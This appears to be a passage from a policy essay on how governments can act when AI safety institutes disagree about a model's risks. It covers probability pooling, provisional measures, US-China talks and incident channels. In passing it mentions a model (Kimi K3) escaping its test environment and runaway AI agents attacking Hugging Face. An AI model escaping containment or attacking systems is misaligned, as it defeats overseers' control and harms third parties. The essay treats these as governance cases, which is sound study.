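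Rival institutes would be tempted to give each other failing assessments. They could limit this temptation by answering each question separately and giving reasons, so that others could check the answers. An institute could still refuse to hand over its logs. A WTO panel may draw unfavorable conclusions from such a refusal, but a peer institute can only publish the question and note that it went unanswered.

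### Do the committees need a court behind them?

If governments answer questions in the committees mainly because they fear a lawsuit, AI institutes have little to copy, since nobody can sue them over a finding. There is some evidence that this fear is the main reason. The minutes read rather like pleadings, with a complainant and a respondent. All 11 disputes that led to rulings under the TBT Agreement were also raised as trade concerns, although in one case the concern came after the lawsuit.

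The committees' agendas have also become crowded since the Appellate Body stopped working. Lachmann notes that members now raise concerns more often. The SPS committee discussed 71 concerns in November 2025, 76 in March 2026 and 79 in June, according to Food Safety News' *Trade concerns rise again at WTO meeting* (2026). In November 2026 it discussed 78, of which 73 had been raised before. The TBT committee discussed 79 that month and heard of progress on three, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). If respondents no longer feared a final ruling, one would expect old complaints to pile up like this. But the agendas would also grow if governments thought the committees had become more useful than litigation.

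Other evidence suggests that the court mattered less. South Korea settled its 11 problems more than a year after the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals. According to the WTO's *Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures Agreement*, members had reported more than half of all SPS concerns as at least partly resolved by 2020, and the share has risen since, though the statistic may be of limited value. The exchanges about China's cybersecurity measures were already stale in June 2018, when the Appellate Body still had judges. A working court had not made China more forthcoming about laws it considered vital to its security. How much a government cares about a rule seems to predict its behaviour better than whether anyone can bring a case against it.

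The Appellate Body's collapse is an imperfect test of how members settle concerns without adjudication, because litigation never stopped. Members started 13 disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* found that panels still follow the Appellate Body's old rulings. Participants in the MPIA can still get a final decision against each other. A better test would compare how often they settle concerns with each other and with the United States. Even that could mislead, since governments that volunteer for binding arbitration may be more cooperative to begin with.

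The duty to answer probably helps even without a court. A government that ignored a question would break a treaty in front of its trading partners, and it will want answers from them at later meetings. The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also meet repeatedly, but they have no such duty. They could agree that any member may put another's published finding on the agenda, and that the member that published it must reply in writing before the next meeting. They would also need to limit how often a member could give the same reply. Otherwise a question about a model could remain unresolved after the model is no longer in use, just as the complaint about mad cow disease has stayed open for many years.

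## Deciding what to do while the disagreement lasts

Governments often have to act before anyone has answered their questions. Suppose two safety institutes have tested a new model. One puts the chance that criminals will use it to cause a major blackout this year at 0.1 per cent, and the other at 20 per cent. The two groups of forecasters were still about that far apart after eight weeks of debating AI catastrophe. The energy minister can't tell which institute is right and has to decide this week whether to restrict the model.

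### Combining two probabilities

The minister could average the two figures, which gives about 10 per cent. She could also average their *log-odds*. The odds of an event are its probability p divided by 1 − p, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that number:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ½ log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + ½ log(p₂ / (1 − p₂)).

The institutes' odds are about 0.001 and 0.25. Averaging their logarithms is the same as taking the square root of their product, which gives odds of 0.0158, or a probability of about 1.6 per cent.

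The choice matters once she applies a simple rule for acting. Let C be the cost of a precaution and L the loss it would avert. The precaution is worth its cost if

p > C / L.

If restricting the model costs $5 billion and a blackout would cost $100 billion, restricting it is worthwhile when the probability of a blackout is above 5 per cent. The minister restricts the model if she averages the probabilities, but not if she averages the log-odds.

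Ordinary averaging is correct if she thinks that only one of the institutes understands the danger and that each is equally likely to be the one. The chance of a blackout is then half of 0.1 per cent plus half of 20 per cent.

The argument for averaging log-odds is that the minister gets the same answer whether she combines the institutes' figures before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose both institutes receive evidence that is four times as likely when a blackout is coming as when one isn't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies its odds of a blackout by four. Averaging log-odds gives the minister 6 per cent in either order. Ordinary averaging gives her 31 per cent if she combines the figures first and 25 per cent if the institutes update first. A defender of ordinary averaging can reply that the evidence should also increase her trust in the institute that was more worried. If she adjusts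 the weights accordingly, she gets 31 per cent both ways.

Averaging log-odds has the better record in practice. In 2014 the statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues compared ways of combining forecasts of world events, and found that averaging the log-odds and then pushing the result further towards 0 or 100 per cent was more accurate than ordinary averaging. But those questions had many forecasters and quick answers, and nobody has a comparable record for AI disasters.

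Each rule also gives one side more power. If a sceptic reports 0.1 per cent, a worried institute can bring the ordinary average up to the 5 per cent threshold by reporting 9.9 per cent, but it would have to report 73 per cent if the log-odds were averaged. Averaging log-odds also lets a sceptic block action against an estimate of 20 per cent by reporting anything below 1.1 per cent, whereas under ordinary averaging even a report of zero would not block it. Governments should therefore choose the rule before the findings arrive, just as two laboratories should agree on a protocol before they see any scores.

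### Agreeing on the action instead

The institutes don't need to agree on a probability if they agree on what to do. Both would support a precaution costing less than $100 million, because that is under 0.1 per cent of the loss, and neither would support one costing more than $20 billion. Warning power companies and paying for extra monitoring might well cost less than $100 million, so the sceptics could support these measures without conceding anything about the probability.

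A temporary precaution can narrow the disagreement further. Suppose that the cost of restricting the model and the danger of a blackout are both spread evenly over a year, and that a cheap joint test would reveal the truth after a month. The minister then has four options, with these expected costs in billions of dollars:

| Option | If p is 10 per cent | If p is 1.6 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the model for the whole year | 5 | 5 |
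| Do nothing | 10 | 1.6 |
| Test for a month, then restrict the model if it is dangerous | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Restrict the model during the test, then decide | 0.9 | 0.5 |

She should order the test however she combines the probabilities. She then only has to decide whether to restrict the model for that month, which would cost about $0.4 billion.

These figures assume that the test is reliable and that she can undo a wrong decision. She can't undo the release of an open-weight model, because people will already have copies. A short delay before release keeps both options open. After release, a ban might avert only a tenth of the loss, so L would fall from $100 billion to $10 billion and the threshold would rise from 5 per cent to 50.

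The simple rule also leaves out who bears the losses. A restriction costs the developer most, while a blackout harms the public, perhaps in another country whose citizens the minister doesn't count. The restriction may also take the model away from people who use it to find and fix security flaws, and C should include that loss. The rule also treats a certain loss of $1 billion as equal to a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion. Many governments would pay extra to avoid the second risk, much as people pay for insurance.

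### Whose finding starts a precaution

When several governments face the same AI model, each can decide for itself what to do. Governments do this today, and it can be quick. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day. The American regulator was still saying on 12 March that it had found no basis for grounding it, but did so a day later. Neither government waited for agreement on the cause, and investigators were still arguing about the failed sensor more than three years later.

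China could protect its passengers because it controls which aircraft enter its airspace, but stopping people from downloading a model is much harder. One country's decision can also affect people in other countries. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models, and that Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 from the public altogether. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable 5. Anyone who is cautious alone may also fall behind. When Anthropic's chief executive announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, ABC News reported in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

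Under *mutual recognition*, governments accept each other's findings, so a model that one institute has cleared can enter every market. Developers avoid repeated tests, but they can also choose the most lenient tester. Most aviation regulators relied on the American approval of the 737 MAX, and the American regulator delegated much of the work to Boeing. AI developers already do most of the testing they cite. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish with their models, and found that 68 per cent were internal and that developers had funded some of the outside evaluators.

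Governments could instead let the stricter finding govern for a fixed time, say 90 days. Or they could prepare a list of modest precautions that begin as soon as any one institute reports a danger. Both rules make it easy to raise an alarm. Suppose there are ten institutes, and each wrongly condemns 5 per cent of safe models and misses 10 per cent of dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, the rules perform as follows:

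| Rule | Safe models restricted | Dangerous models cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One institute decides | 5 per cent | 10 per cent |
| One clearance out of ten is enough | Almost none | 65 per cent |
| One alarm out of ten is enough | 40 per cent | Almost none |
| Two alarms out of ten are needed | 9 per cent | Almost none |

If only one model in 100 is really dangerous, acting on a single institute's alarm would be wrong about 39 times out of 40. Requiring a second institute to raise the alarm would prevent most of these mistakes and miss few additional dangerous models. In practice, the institutes would share some errors because they use the same benchmarks and software. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, no rule would do better than a single institute.

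These figures also hold only if everyone is honest. Under the 90-day rule, a government could report a danger just to keep a rival's model off the market. GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking for about a month, so a 90-day restriction could outlast a model's entire lead. Governments could discourage such reports by requiring the institute to share its logs immediately and by refusing to renew a restriction without new evidence.

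Automatic precautions have a different weakness, which is that their trigger may leave out something important. Before the swine flu pandemic of 2009, some European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect when the World Health Organization declared a full pandemic. The declaration depended on how far the virus had spread, so the contracts tied an expensive response to spread when severity mattered as much. The organisation's experts were right about the spread, but the disease turned out to be mild for most people. Governments were left with many unused doses, and critics accused the organisation of helping the manufacturers.

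An institute may also hesitate to report a finding if it knows that doing so will trigger an expensive response. Governments could reduce both problems by linking the first alarm to cheap steps, such as warning the operators of power stations and banks, and requiring a second institute's confirmation before anything that costs billions.

### Provisional measures in trade law

The WTO's food safety agreement contains a tested rule for temporary precautions. Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement lets a country restrict imports before it has the risk assessment that the agreement normally requires. Trade judges have drawn four conditions from it:

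1. The scientific evidence is insufficient for an adequate risk assessment.
2. The country bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. It seeks the further information it needs for a more objective assessment.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

A measure that fails any one of these conditions loses the protection of the article.

Japan lost a case on the third and fourth conditions in 1999. Japan had required American exporters to fumigate fruit such as apples and cherries against the codling moth, and to prove separately for each variety that the treatment worked. The United States argued that a treatment that worked on one variety would work on the others. Japan defended the requirement as provisional. The Appellate Body found that the information Japan had collected did not address whether variety made any difference. It also found that Japan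 had taken too long to review the rule, even though the agreement had been in force for only about four years, because the missing information was fairly easy to get. A reasonable period for review therefore depends on how hard it is to get the missing information.

Another Japanese case, in 2003, clarified the first condition. Japan had restricted American apples because of fire blight, a bacterial disease that scientists had studied for some 200 years. The judges held that uncertainty alone doesn't allow a country to use Article 5.7, and that the evidence must be too limited to support an adequate assessment. In 2006, a WTO panel applied the same test to nine bans on genetically modified crops in six European countries. It rejected the bans because the EU's own scientific committees had already assessed the crops. In the dispute over hormones in beef, the Appellate Body added that new studies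 can make evidence insufficient even if it was sufficient before.

The SPS Agreement doesn't cover AI models, but a government could adopt its conditions voluntarily. Conflicting findings alone would not meet them. CAISI and DeepSeek, for example, both had plenty of evidence about V4 but drew different conclusions from it. Kimi K3's escape from its test environment fits the conditions better, since the public had one firm's account, a reply from the institute that built the test, and no agreed explanation. A government that restricted the model on that basis would have to arrange a rerun in a repaired environment and reconsider the restriction when the result came in.

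Japan could have kept its rule for years longer if no judge had examined it, and the WTO no longer has a working appeal court. A provisional measure on an AI model should therefore have an expiry date, so that the government has to make a new case to keep the restriction, instead of the developer having to sue to remove it.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China, the two governments that most need a common procedure, have so far agreed only to talk. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to begin official talks on AI. The last such talks were in May 2024, and *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called the gap remarkable given the pace of the technology. China announced the new talks as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had issued no matching statement by July, when Asia Society published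 *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of the agencies involved.

Observers disagree about why the earlier talks, in Geneva, led nowhere. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political officials, with the discussion drifting towards politics and trade. Asia Society argues that both sides sent generalists who had neither the technical capacity nor the authority to follow up. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists China's science and industry ministries among the participants, so the Chinese delegation was not purely political, but the list doesn't show whether anyone in the room had tested a model.

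On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York for talks on trade and AI (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). Expectations were low, and the analyst Paul Triolo had predicted that a first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (quoted in Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

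Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week and agreed to set up a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, continued to call it artificial intelligence in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Both governments promised another round of talks in November.

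Bessent raised expectations on 10 November when he said the dialogue in Shenzhen, where the APEC summit was about to begin, would include sharing methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing them would have helped with disputes like the one over V4, since each country could at least have learned how the other measures danger.

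On 19 November Trump told the summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that governments had to manage carefully. He then rejected regulation, though reporters heard the key word differently. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", while Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation. The first wording would also cover strict American rules, while the second is aimed at international ones. Under either wording, he ruled out a global regulator. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

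The only result Bessent announced afterwards was an agreement between the two presidents that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the same interview he described a narrower promise, that neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement. Only the first version would rule out a small strike chosen by software.

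Neither government seems to have announced any exchange of testing methods between officials in Shenzhen. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. Trump and Xi are to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The statement on weapons resembles one from 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each thought restraint wise for its own reasons, and they said so at the same time. Rivals who disagree about how likely a danger is can therefore still agree on a precaution, provided each would have taken it anyway.

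MacCarthy and Schonander want each side in the new talks to share what it knows about testing, with neither offering concessions. They think red lines should wait until there is some trust. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain AI development in both countries, but more in China. His approach would achieve more if it worked, but it would give China an obvious reason to suspect that the safety talks were meant to keep it behind. Sharing knowledge about testing is also difficult, because Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a model without access to it, and officials in Washington may see a request for access as an attempt to obtain American technology.

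### Reporting an incident without agreeing on its cause

The incident channel could be valuable even if the dialogue produces little, because two governments can agree that something happened without agreeing on why. In September, Bessent blamed OpenAI's management, not the agents, for an attack by runaway AI agents on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Another government might blame the agents' training or weak security at Hugging Face. It would still want to know immediately that agents were attacking websites so it could protect its own.

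Reporting an incident promptly matters most when it looks hostile. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina warned that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has raised the same concern about cyber incidents. Telling the other side that an agent has escaped and that nobody ordered the attack could prevent retaliation, if the other side believed it.

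Nuclear accidents provide the closest precedent. After the Soviet Union kept silent about Chernobyl for almost three days in 1986, governments negotiated a convention that requires a country to report an accident whose radiation may cross its borders. The report should include the time, the place and the "assumed or established" cause. A government can therefore send a warning before its investigators have confirmed the cause.

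The convention depends on someone admitting that an accident happened. In the autumn of 2017, stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air. No country reported a release, despite the duty to do so, because reporting would have meant accepting blame. French and other scientists traced the ruthenium to the southern Urals in Russia, where the Mayak nuclear plant reprocesses spent fuel, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible. AI incidents would be even easier to conceal because there are no equivalent stations to detect them.

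A warning also has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia. The notice didn't reach the radar crews, who saw what might have been an American missile. Officers activated Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before the rocket fell into the sea.

The US-China channel has not visibly solved either problem. In October, a commentator close to Chinese state media said in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that negotiators still had to define a major risk, agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what data, and set consequences for a country that failed to report. By mid-November, there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

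Penalties for silence could help, but governments would then argue over whether an incident had met the threshold. The two countries might do better to begin with a short form giving the time, the systems affected, whether the incident is ongoing, and a contact who can answer questions. They should allow "unknown" as the cause and agree that sending the form is not an admission of fault.

### Who tests and who decides

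The minister with two probabilities needs p from people who understand the model, and C and L from people who can weigh costs for the whole country. In both Washington and Beijing, the two groups mostly work in different places, which Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap".

CAISI has more experience of testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it can't license a model or stop its release, and developers cooperate voluntarily. Its position is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. The security agencies have authority but little practice at interpreting benchmark results or judging how a model will behave in use. The Treasury leads the talks with China, although it has not traditionally dealt with AI and Bessent has only a small staff for it.

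In China, public AI services need the internet regulator's approval, and other ministries control industrial policy and policing. No agency specialises in evaluating the risks of the most advanced models. CnAISDA doesn't test models itself, though several of its member institutions do. The foreign ministry conducts the diplomacy but can't direct the security services or the army. Asia Society concludes that support from the two leaders can open a channel between these agencies but won't keep it working on such a complicated subject.

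There is at least one exception. Since April 2024, experts at the US nuclear security agency and national laboratories, who have official responsibility for the danger, have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society therefore suggests weapons of mass destruction as an early topic for technical exchange with China, since neither government wants such knowledge to spread to others. But the details are among the hardest to share, so a first exchange might have to be limited to how each side decides that a model has become dangerous.

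### Do findings change what companies do?

All these rules assume that somebody acts on a finding. The best evidence on whether anybody does comes from Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. Its researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 findings about frontier models. They judged 179 of the findings to be significant risks. For 154 of these, or 86 per cent, they found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of a slightly larger group of 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

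Companies may have acted on some of the 86 per cent of serious findings that had no recorded response. A response counted only if it was public and credited to the finding, and a developer may prefer to repair a fault quietly. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR had already argued something similar, but Anthropic gave its own expectations as the reason, so a count that requires credit would probably miss such a case. Companies may also have good grounds for rejecting some findings, as AISI thought Moonshot had over Kimi K3's escape.

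Still, a government can't rely on repairs that nobody can see. If it leaves a model on the market because it assumes the developer will fix a known fault, it is estimating p without knowing whether the repair took place. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for access, response and follow-up like those used for food, drugs and aviation. Evaluators could start without any new law. When a developer releases its next model, they could rerun the tests that exposed faults in the previous one. They would then detect unannounced repairs and find out whether the announced ones had worked.
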